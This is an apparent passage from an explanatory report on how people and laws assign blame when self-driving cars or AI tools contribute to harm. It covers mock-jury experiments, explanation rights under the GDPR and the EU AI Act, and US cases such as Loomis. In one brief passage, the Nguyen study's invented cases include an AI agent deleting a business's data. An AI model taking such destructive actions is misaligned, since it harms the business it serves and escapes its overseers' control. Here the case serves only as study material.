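However, the median award was $100,000 in both versions, so the typical judge treated the two taxis alike. The averages differed because of the extremes. For example, nine judges awarded nothing in the self-driving version, compared with 21 in the human-driven one. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure. Some who did may have imagined a harder impact from the self-driving taxi, since human drivers often brake just before they hit someone.

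A much larger experiment in Korea could show whether the bias also appears in ordinary traffic accidents. For *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (2026), Cho and colleagues had 4,200 adults act as mock judges in six accidents each. Participants watched a short animation of each crash, divided the fault on a slider and set damages for pain and suffering. In one type of crash, which closely resembles the invented one between A and B, the defendant turns left at night across the path of a car going straight. Another 2,000 people judged the same accidents in everyday language, which should show whether legal terms change the answers.

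The researchers' registration, last updated in March 2026, marks the experiment as completed but gives no results. Their pilot with 300 people found some bias against autonomous cars in the division of fault but none in the damages.

### Dangers that a driver should have seen coming

In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) tested whether people hold machines to a higher standard in every situation or only where they expect machines to do better. They had 206 UK adults imagine riding in a car during six traffic incidents. Half read that an experienced driver was in control and half that an advanced computer system was, both with an impeccable safety record.

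Participants blamed the computer more than the human driver in five of the six incidents, such as one in which a child ran out between parked cars. They blamed the driver more in the sixth, in which pedestrians stepped into the road from in front of a stopped bus. They blamed the computer more only when the incident caused damage or injury, not when it was a near miss.

Zhang and colleagues think the bus scenario was different because the stopped bus served as a warning. An experienced driver who sees one should guess that someone may walk out from in front of it. A child who runs out leaves time only to react, and people expect computers to react quickly. In a second experiment, with 200 people, the researchers changed only the strength of the warning. In one scenario, the pedestrian either faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out, or faced away and stepped backwards. Participants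 tended to blame the human driver more when the warning was strong and the computer more when it was weak. The effect was small and only just statistically significant.

It is hard to say how this would apply to a left turn. The oncoming car is in plain view, so a human driver has plenty of warning, but people probably also expect a computer to be good at measuring the car's speed.

Trust followed a different pattern from blame. Even after the bus incident, participants did not trust the computer more than the driver. Their trust in the computer after an incident correlated strongly with their earlier trust in self-driving cars, at about 0.6. That earlier trust had no significant connection with how much they blamed the computer. If the same is true of fault software, a trust questionnaire sent after a disputed ratio would partly measure what customers already thought of AI.

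### A person and a machine in the same car

Many automated cars still need a person to watch the road. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), people read about cars with a main driver and a back-up meant to correct the main driver's errors. Each could be a person or a machine, and in every case the car killed a pedestrian.

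When the main driver was on a safe course and the back-up swerved into the pedestrian, participants put most of the blame on the back-up, whether it was a person or a machine. When the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the back-up failed to step in, both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the person more than the machine, whichever was the main driver.

Participants also blamed the car and its maker less when a person was present. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated that blame at 75.6 when the machine drove alone, 59.5 when a person was the back-up and 48.5 when a person drove with the machine as back-up. The machine failed to avoid the pedestrian in all three cases.

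Awad and colleagues worry that juries will go too easy on manufacturers, which would then have less reason to make their cars safer. The person received more blame than the machine in all five experiments, but the size of the gap varied. It was about 17 points in the first two experiments and only 2.6 points in the last, which had a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. A difference that small may not matter much to a jury.

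These results may be consistent with the judges' harsher treatment of the self-driving taxi, because the comparisons were different. The judges divided fault between a taxi and a pedestrian, and no one else could have stopped the self-driving taxi. In the shared cars, a person could have prevented the death and did not. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that high expectations of machines could produce both results, because people expect a machine to avoid even a careless pedestrian and think badly of a person who misuses or fails to supervise a capable machine.

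Zhang and colleagues point out that one experiment in which participants judged automation more harshly called the machine's failure a "malfunction" and the person's "inattentiveness", so participants may have been reacting to the wording.

Nearly all of these participants were onlookers, and people inside the car may assign blame differently. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving-simulator experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which another car clearly caused a collision. People who drove themselves blamed the other car, while people using the automated system blamed the system. A driver whose insurer uses AI might likewise blame the software for a bad result caused by the other driver's false statement.

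### Blame that the law does not allow

US courts can't assign a share of fault to an AI system because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people assign blame when they learn this. They recruited 199 US adults as mock jurors and gave each two of four invented cases about generative AI, none involving a crash. In one, a fraudster used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, and in another, an AI agent deleted a business's data.

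The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided the fault again. The table shows three jurors who gave the same first answer in one case. It also shows how much the victim would recover on a hypothetical loss of 10,000 if the law simply deducted the victim's share of fault.

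| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Victim recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| Second answer, juror 1 | 10% | 55% | 35% | | 9,000 |
| Second answer, juror 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | | 8,800 |
| Second answer, juror 3 | 25% | 30% | 45% | | 7,500 |

Juror 1 gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror 2 scaled up the other three shares in proportion, which raised the victim's from 10% to about 12%, or 10 / (100 − 15). Juror 3 reduced the company's share and increased the victim's and the user's.

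About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. In 73% of those answers, part of the AI's share later moved to the victim or the user. Excluding people like juror 2, the figure falls to 27%. Which figure matters more depends on whether a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. If it should, even juror 2 gave the victim less than they were owed.

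If a fault ratio is wrong, people might similarly shift some of the blame from the software to the claims handler who approved the ratio, or to B for settling without checking the speed figure.

Nguyen and colleagues also told the jurors about legal thresholds, such as a rule that denies payment to victims with half or more of the fault, and showed them how each percentage would change the payment. Few jurors then changed a share of fault enough to cross a threshold. This is some evidence against Best and Donohue's view that juries fit the percentage to the payment, though an online juror has no real victim to feel sorry for. The jurors who did cross a threshold tended to explain the change with a new argument about the facts, and didn't mention the rule or the money.

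### What a car's account of a crash has to show

To divide fault for a crash involving a self-driving car, a court needs to know why the car did what it did, and the best evidence may be inside the car. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger argue in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers* that an explanation is useful in court only if it helps to prove something the law requires. Claims against the manufacturer usually require proof that a defect caused the harm, while claims against the user usually require proof that a breach of duty caused it.

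Many explanation tools only give feature weights, for example by colouring the areas of a camera image that most influenced the software's decision. Suppose A's car was driving itself when it turned left across B's path. A coloured image might show that B's headlights had a strong influence. That would suggest that the software had detected B's car, but it wouldn't explain why A's car turned anyway.

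A causal account could be much more useful. In an invented example, it might show that B was 50 metres away when A's car began a turn that needed 4 seconds. The software estimated B's speed at 40 km/h, which would have brought him to the crossing point in 4.5 seconds, after A's car had cleared it. B was doing 60 km/h and arrived in 3 seconds. With the correct speed, the software would have waited.

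The same figures also help to decide B's share of the blame. If the limit was 50 km/h and B had kept to it, B would have arrived in 3.6 seconds, and the cars would still have collided unless someone braked. On these figures, B's speeding did not cause the collision, though it may have made the damage worse. A chart that automatically adds ten points for speeding would not account for this.

B's lawyer would still have to find out whether the wrong estimate came from a broken sensor, a poor design or training that did not cover such conditions. Records of how often other cars of the same model made the same error would help. If A was supposed to supervise the car, the court would also want to know what information A had received from the car before and during the turn, and whether A could have overridden the car.

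Counterfactual explanations look better suited to this, because lawyers already ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's mistake. But Buiten and colleagues warn that current methods do not reliably separate causes from correlations. A method might indicate that the car would have waited if B's headlights had been brighter, even though brightness was only correlated with closeness in the training data.

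A court can ask whether the manufacturer tested the car for the relevant conditions and marketed it responsibly. It doesn't always need to know exactly what happened inside the software. Buiten and colleagues would not accept "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know" as an excuse from a manufacturer.

A language model could turn technical records into an account that lawyers can follow. Xu, Zhan and Taylor (2024) reviewed 31 studies in *What to Explain and How?* and concluded that such accounts must be accurate, relevant to the legal issues and faithful to how the system reasoned. They found no earlier research on using language models for this purpose in accidents with autonomous cars. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their accounts can still be unfaithful, so the car's log of its speed estimates before the crash is better evidence.

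### When an AI-assisted judgement is wrong

Much less research covers blame when the machine advised on a legal decision. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 adults read about a recommendation in a legal case that gave too little weight to mitigating information and led to an inappropriate result. Each read one of three versions, then separately rated how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were, from 1 to 7.

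| What the AI did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility | Trust in the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 | 3.15 |
| Recommended a result that the reviewer could change or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 | 3.52 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 | 3.73 |

The more the AI did, the less responsibility participants gave the reviewer and the more they gave the AI. The reviewer's responsibility dropped more between the first two versions, even though the reviewer in the second could still inspect the evidence and reject the recommendation. Claims handlers who receive a proposed ratio from software are often in that position.

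Participants trusted the AI more when it had done most of the flawed analysis than when it had only organised documents. They may have assumed that a system with a bigger job must be more capable.

The experiment can't show whether the AI's role, the reviewer's authority or the opportunities to step in made the difference, because all three changed together. Liu and Li acknowledge this and several other weaknesses. They left out 18 of 318 records and can't say exactly why, and they have no record of registering their plan in advance. Their responsibility score combines blame, legal responsibility and a duty to prevent errors, which are different things. The participants were all aged 18 to 35 and had no legal expertise.

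Average blame scores may hide a sharp division of opinion. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 people in total, found that blame for a machine depended mainly on whether people thought a machine could be blamed at all. Those who thought so blamed it as much as they blamed anyone else involved, and the others did not blame it. It made little or no difference how unfair or harmful the machine's behaviour was. A high average score for an AI may therefore depend more on how many respondents think machines can be blamed than on how badly the AI performed.

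### Nobody to answer, or the wrong person

Blaming an AI system does little for the person it harmed. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 US residents about harm caused by a person, an AI program or a robot in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the people. Yet most doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or give it what it deserved. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to compensate anyone.

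Philosophers call part of this problem the responsibility gap. When a system learns and acts for itself, perhaps no person had enough knowledge or control to be responsible for what it did. If a wrong fault ratio left B 1,000 short, the handler could say that the software proposed it, the insurer that a trained employee approved it, and the software company that its product only gives advice.

Some critics think the gap is exaggerated. Lima and colleagues cite an argument that people who choose to use a system they neither understand nor control are responsible for that choice. This seems right for an insurer, which decides whether to buy the software and can test it first, but it is much less convincing for a handler whose employer requires its use.

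The opposite worry is that the wrong person takes the blame. Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator can absorb too much of the responsibility for an automated system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. According to *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), earlier research found that people held even the occupants of fully automated cars responsible for crashes the occupants could not control, partly because they thought the occupants should have foreseen the harm.

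People do seem to hold someone somewhat less responsible when they have less power. In Liu and Li's experiment, the reviewer who mainly looked for procedural errors was held least responsible, though 3.87 out of 7 is still a lot for someone who did so little of the analysis. Both worries can also come true at once, with part of the blame going to software that can't pay or apologise and part to a reviewer who had little chance of catching the mistake.

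In the experiment by Awad and colleagues, adding a human back-up cut the blame on the car and its maker by 16 points. If people think about fault software in the same way, an insurer or software company has a reason to keep a human reviewer on every file, even one who never changes a fault ratio, because the reviewer's presence could reduce the blame on the company.

The reviewer has a reason to accept the AI's recommendation, because doing so may offer some protection from blame. Liu and Li's participants held a reviewer who used an AI recommendation less responsible than one who decided alone. Awad and colleagues mention a similar suspicion that judges rely on risk scores to reduce their own responsibility. Liu and Li did not include a reviewer who overruled the AI and was wrong, but if Martínez Cristóbal is right about Spanish officials, that reviewer would get the most blame.

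Buiten and colleagues would ask when the user of an automated car could rely on the system, what information the user had for checking it, and whether the user could override it. The same questions suit a claims handler. An insurer could record which evidence the handler opened, how long the file was on screen and whether the handler had permission to change the ratio. The record would be evidence against the insurer if the handler had two minutes and saw only the percentage, but against the handler if they watched footage of B keeping to the limit and still approved ten points for speeding.

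## Legal duties to explain and to keep a human in charge

Suppose the left-turn crash happened in the European Union, which has unusually detailed rules on automated decisions. Driver A's insurer offers B 7,000 because its software proposed a 70:30 split, and B wants to know why he was assigned 30% of the fault. What he can demand depends mainly on how much a claims handler did before the offer went out, and on whether the dispute reaches a court or an arbitrator.

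The EU's Motor Insurance Directive gives an insurer three months to make a reasoned offer, or to give a reasoned reply if liability is in dispute. This duty applies whether or not the insurer used AI, so B should get some reasons. But a letter that cites the chart and B's speed could be enough, and it need not mention the software.

### Decisions made solely by a machine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if a law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. B has no contract with A's insurer, so the insurer would need a law that allows the decision or B's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person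 can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. People subject to these decisions can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Most of this depends on whether the decision was "solely" automated. If the handler watched the footage and agreed with 70:30, a person made the decision and B has no right to an account of the software's logic. If the handler clicked "approve" without opening the file, B has a good argument that the decision was solely automated. European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

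The EU's top court has also read the rule broadly. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, a credit agency's score counted as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. By analogy, a fault ratio that handlers almost always approve could count too. But *SCHUFA* concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the court has not ruled on cases where an employee approves the output of their own company's software.

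B would also struggle to prove what the handler did. The insurer can avoid the duty by saying that a person decided, and only the insurer knows how long the file was open. A record of what the handler looked at would help B establish his right to an explanation and help decide who was to blame for a mistake.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

If the right applies, the leading case on what it requires is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

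The court held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a form she can understand. She must be able to tell which of her data the company used, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The table applies the ruling to invented replies from A's insurer, assuming the software made the decision.

| What the insurer sends B | Is it enough? |
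| --- | --- |
| The software's complete formula | No. A complex formula is not an intelligible explanation. |
| A detailed log of every processing step | No, because it is not concise. |
| "We gave all the circumstances equal weight", when the software did not | No. The explanation must describe what the software actually did. |
| "Your car's GPS put you at 65 km/h in a 50 zone. The chart sets your share at 20% and adds ten points for speeding. At 50 km/h, you would have borne 20%." | Probably. |

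The last reply includes a counterfactual, and the court suggested that telling a person the extent to which different data would have changed the result could be enough. The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation, so a fluent rationale that the software generated after calculating the number should not qualify.

B should also ask for a copy of his data. His best chance of recovering another 1,000 is to show that the speed figure is wrong, and an accurate account of the logic would not reveal an error in that figure. The court treated access to data for checking their accuracy as a separate right.

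The insurer cannot refuse all disclosure by claiming that the method is a trade secret or that the file contains A's personal data. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much B may see. The ruling also rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court had wanted the customer to receive much more, including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's requirements as the standard. A similar list of other drivers' results could help B by showing whether other speeding drivers also received ten points, which he cannot learn from an explanation of his own case.

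### When fault software is high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some AI systems and puts its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. In insurance, the high-risk class covers only systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) expressly exclude car insurance from this class. They also exclude software that checks claims or calculates payments, even in health insurance.

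The entry on justice in the same list covers AI meant to help courts establish the facts, interpret the law and apply it to the case, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration (European Union, 2024). An insurer making an offer is a party to the dispute and does not act for a court, so its motor-fault tool is not high-risk under either entry. The same software could become high-risk if a court or arbitrator used it to help decide a case.

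| Who uses the fault software | High-risk? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's insurer, to make an offer | No | The list does not cover motor claims |
| B's lawyer, or an expert B hires | No | They act for a party |
| An expert the court appoints | Possibly | The expert may be acting for the court |
| A mediator helping the parties reach a voluntary settlement | Generally no | The result does not normally bind them |
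| A complaints body whose decisions bind only the insurer | Yes | It is enough to bind one side |
| A judge, to draft the ruling | Yes | The software applies law to facts |

This follows the Commission's reading, which could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) were not yet final in May 2026 and state that they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

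Whether software is high-risk also depends on its task. A keyword search engine for judges is not high-risk, but TrafficRAG would be if a court used it, because it analyses the facts of the crash to pick provisions and past cases, and then drafts a conclusion. Its developers could not avoid this by splitting it into small modules, since the Commission would assess the combined system. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft has missed can be exempt. The Act thus places fewer demands on software used after the judge has formed a view. Forming a view before seeing the AI's advice also helped in some of the experiments on such advice.

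The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply if a handler really reviews the ratio, but the Commission says that adding a person does not stop a listed system from being high-risk under the AI Act.

Leaving out insurers makes some sense, because B can refuse an insurer's offer and sue, whereas he cannot simply refuse a judgment. But the Act gives B the most protection in court, and few drivers go to court over fault.

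### Human oversight and the right to an explanation

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

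Few laws name automation bias as directly as Article 14 does, but awareness is a weak remedy. Field studies have found that some officials who could change a rating rarely did so. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A court could train its judges about automation bias, give them an override button and still have no evidence that they notice wrong ratios. It could test whether they do by planting a few files with known mistakes among their cases.

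Under the Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (European Union, 2024), a person can also demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it also applies when a human made the final decision. If a judge used fault software to reach the 70:30 split, B could ask what part the software had played, but he could not use Article 86 against A's insurer.

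In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main duties for these listed systems, including human oversight, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which keeps its original date of 2 August 2026. Obligations that the amendments do not address keep their original dates, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

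The right to an explanation formally applies already, but it may have no effect for another year, because it covers only high-risk systems and the article that classifies them as high-risk is among those postponed. Courts will have to decide, since one could also argue that Article 86 relies only on the list of high-risk systems, which has not changed. For systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, the Act will generally apply only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

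Part of the Act still applies to an insurer's motor-fault tool. All organisations that use AI at work must take measures to support the development of their staff's "AI literacy". The Omnibus weakened this duty, which previously required them to aim for a sufficient level of literacy.

### What judges must explain

Judges in Europe already owe the parties reasons, under the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. At a minimum, they must address the arguments that could decide the case, but they need not address every point. If B argues that the speed figure belonged to another car, the judge must address this because B's share of the fault depends on it, but can leave out his complaint that the report called his grey car silver.

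The parties are also entitled to see the material the court holds. A software report proposing a 70:30 split of fault might count as such material, but Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, found no case law on what these rights mean for AI. The AI Act's rule on labelling AI-written text is unlikely to help. It applies to text published to inform the public, with an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Most judgments would probably qualify for the exception.

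Some legal scholars would therefore expand the duty to give reasons. A judge who used AI would have to disclose:

- which system and version it was, and at what stage of the case the judge used it
- how the judge checked the output, and which parts of the judgment the AI wrote
- whether the AI changed the judge's first view of the case
- how the system works in general and, where necessary, how it reached its output in this case.

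In December 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published voluntary guidelines for courts that take a similar approach. Under the 2024 consultation draft, judges should tell the parties when they use AI and how far it informed the decision, and should mark text from generative AI, for example with quotation marks.

Such disclosure would tell B that there was a software proposal to challenge. The third item may be the most useful, but a judge can answer it reliably only if they wrote down their own view before seeing the AI's. A judge who saw the AI's 70:30 split first can't easily know what they would have decided without it.

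The technical part is harder to defend. Few judges could explain a neural network, and the explanation tools they would need often give only an approximation. Writing the technical explanation would take some of the time the AI was meant to save, and B might miss the sentence about his speed among pages on training data. Judges could also have to answer for a software company's design choices. Fuller duties to explain could lead to more appeals about the reasoning alone, as reportedly happened in Brazil and Mexico, where courts already demand fuller reasons. A short statement from the judge, with one technical document from the supplier for all cases, would avoid much of this.

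### The United States after Loomis

The starting point in American law is a criminal case, *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The tool's maker kept its method secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the tool weighed his answers. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score.

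But the court barred judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also include a warning to judges about its weaknesses, including its secret method and concerns that such tools rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

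On that reasoning, B could check the speed figure but could not demand to know why speeding counted ten points against him. This would hardly matter with a public chart, where he can look up the adjustment, but with software that learned its own weights from past cases, he would be missing half of what he needs. A judge who has been swayed by a score can also easily appear to meet the demand for independent reasons by listing the defendant's record and the seriousness of the crime.

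Some states have since gone further. A 2019 Idaho law opened the data behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection, let defendants see the calculations behind their own scores and stopped companies from using trade secrecy to block this. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court let defence experts examine the source code of a program that had analysed DNA evidence, under an order to keep it confidential. Since 2025, Virginia has required a human to make bail, sentencing and parole decisions, and has allowed people to challenge an AI tool's recommendation.

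These rules all concern criminal justice and would not help B with an insurer. Many states have adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which the national association of state insurance regulators issued in 2023. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for testing and supervising their AI, including in claims handling. It mainly covers how insurers manage their systems, so B would benefit only indirectly.

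### Explanations as a means of contesting a decision

Under both the EU rights and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an explanation is meant to help a person contest a decision. Neither establishes why contesting a decision is valuable, and Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that the reason affects what an explanation must contain.

One reason is to correct errors. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe an economic version from the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, the father of Eric Posner. On this view, a legal procedure should keep the total of two costs, those of wrong decisions and those of the procedure itself, as low as possible. An explanation is then worth giving if:

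Errors it prevents × cost to society of each error > cost of the explanations

Suppose explaining 1,000 fault decisions costs 20 each, or 20,000 in all, and each error costs society 1,000. The explanations would be worthwhile only if they prevented more than 20 errors. If they prevented only 15, B would get no explanation, even if his own ratio was wrong.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of trade. If the law entitles B to 8,000, giving him 7,000 wrongs him, and savings elsewhere do not cancel the wrong. But Dworkin did not think people had a right to the most accurate procedure possible, and he left democracies to decide how much to spend on avoiding mistakes.

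Whichever version is right, correcting errors requires an explanation that is specific to the case and faithful to how the software reached its result. If the report gives B's speed as the reason for finding him at fault, but the software based that finding on the type of car he drove, B will waste his effort disputing his speed.

The other reason is respect for the litigant as a person who can reason and answer back. A court should not simply process the case as if it were an object. On this view, B needs specific reasons that he can dispute, but those reasons may not have to reveal what actually caused the output. Some philosophers add that nobody inspects a judge's brain for hidden motives, so demanding more of a machine would be a double standard.

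That argument is weaker for fault ratios than for verdicts. "A failed to yield and B was speeding" supports a 75:25 split about as well as a 70:30 split. If the stated reasons do not determine the ratio, B has to know how it was chosen.

A further view, which Metikoš and van Domselaar call relational, rests on the fact that people's sense of their own worth depends partly on how institutions treat them. On this view, an explanation should show care and neutrality and give the person a voice. Above all, it must make sense to the actual B, who may have little time, money or technical knowledge.

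Respect alone could leave B worse off, because a courteous but unfaithful explanation might make him feel heard while the wrong 30% stands. Metikoš has called such explanations "procedural sedatives". He and van Domselaar favour the relational view but also want people to be able to contest decisions effectively, which requires explanations that are specific, understandable and faithful. They would accept this even if courts had to use simpler and sometimes less accurate models. They suggest that better challenges from litigants could make up for the lost accuracy, but nobody seems to have tested this. Where a fault chart applies, a simpler model may lose little accuracy, because the rule itself is simple.

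### The limits of explanation and the alternatives

Critics of explanation rights warn of a "transparency fallacy". Most litigants cannot audit an AI system, and neither can most of their lawyers. The right also leaves this work to the person with the least time and money, and it lets a company claim to have dealt with the problem once it has sent out explanations.

Metikoš and van Domselaar reply that litigants should not be the only ones who look for errors, but that they still deserve a real chance to do so. Their reply is persuasive for factual mistakes. B does not need to understand a neural network to say that his light was green or that A had no headlights on, and he may be the only person with a reason to say it. The reply is much less persuasive for systematic mistakes. If the software gave every oncoming driver five points too many, each explanation would look reasonable on its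 own.

The main alternatives find different mistakes.

| Safeguard | Would it find a wrong speed figure in B's file? | Would it find five extra points for every oncoming driver? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation to B | Yes, if it gives the figure and B knows better | Hardly ever |
| Independent audit of a sample | Only if the sample includes his file | Probably, if the sample is large enough |
| Published error rates | No | Yes, if they show the direction of errors for each type of accident |
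| Easy appeal | Yes, if B appeals and someone checks the evidence | Only if someone looks for patterns in the results |

An audit of 200 files out of 10,000 would have a 2% chance of including B's. It could still reveal a bias against drivers like him, as long as the auditors divided fault themselves before seeing the software's figure. Auditors also need records of the evidence, the software version and any changes by staff. Some scholars would prioritise such records over explanations, because outsiders can use them to review the whole process, including how the organisation chose and tested the system.

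Published error rates would help B decide how far to trust the software before he looked at his own case. But since no case has a single correct ratio, someone must first define an error. An insurer could report how often its ratios fell outside the range that several independent assessors considered reasonable, with separate figures for left turns and rear-end collisions. Counting only the ratios that drivers overturn would be easier but misleading, because many drivers who receive a wrong ratio never complain.

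Making appeals easier can partly replace an explanation. Disputing the ratio cost B 200 and could win him 1,000, so it was worthwhile only if he put the chance of an error above 20%. If a review were free and took an hour of his time, which he valued at 50, the threshold would fall to 5%. B guessed 10% without any explanation, so he would now ask for a review. Many drivers whose ratios were right would also ask for one, and if one ratio in ten were wrong, about nine reviews in ten might change nothing.

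EU law is moving towards easier review of automated decisions in consumer disputes. According to the European Commission, 2025 amendments to the dispute resolution rules require dispute bodies to tell the parties when they use automated means to decide a case, and let the parties ask for a human to review the outcome. The right covers simple software as well as AI, so B would not have to prove which kind the body had used. How useful the review is will depend on whether the reviewer starts from the evidence or from the 70:30 split.
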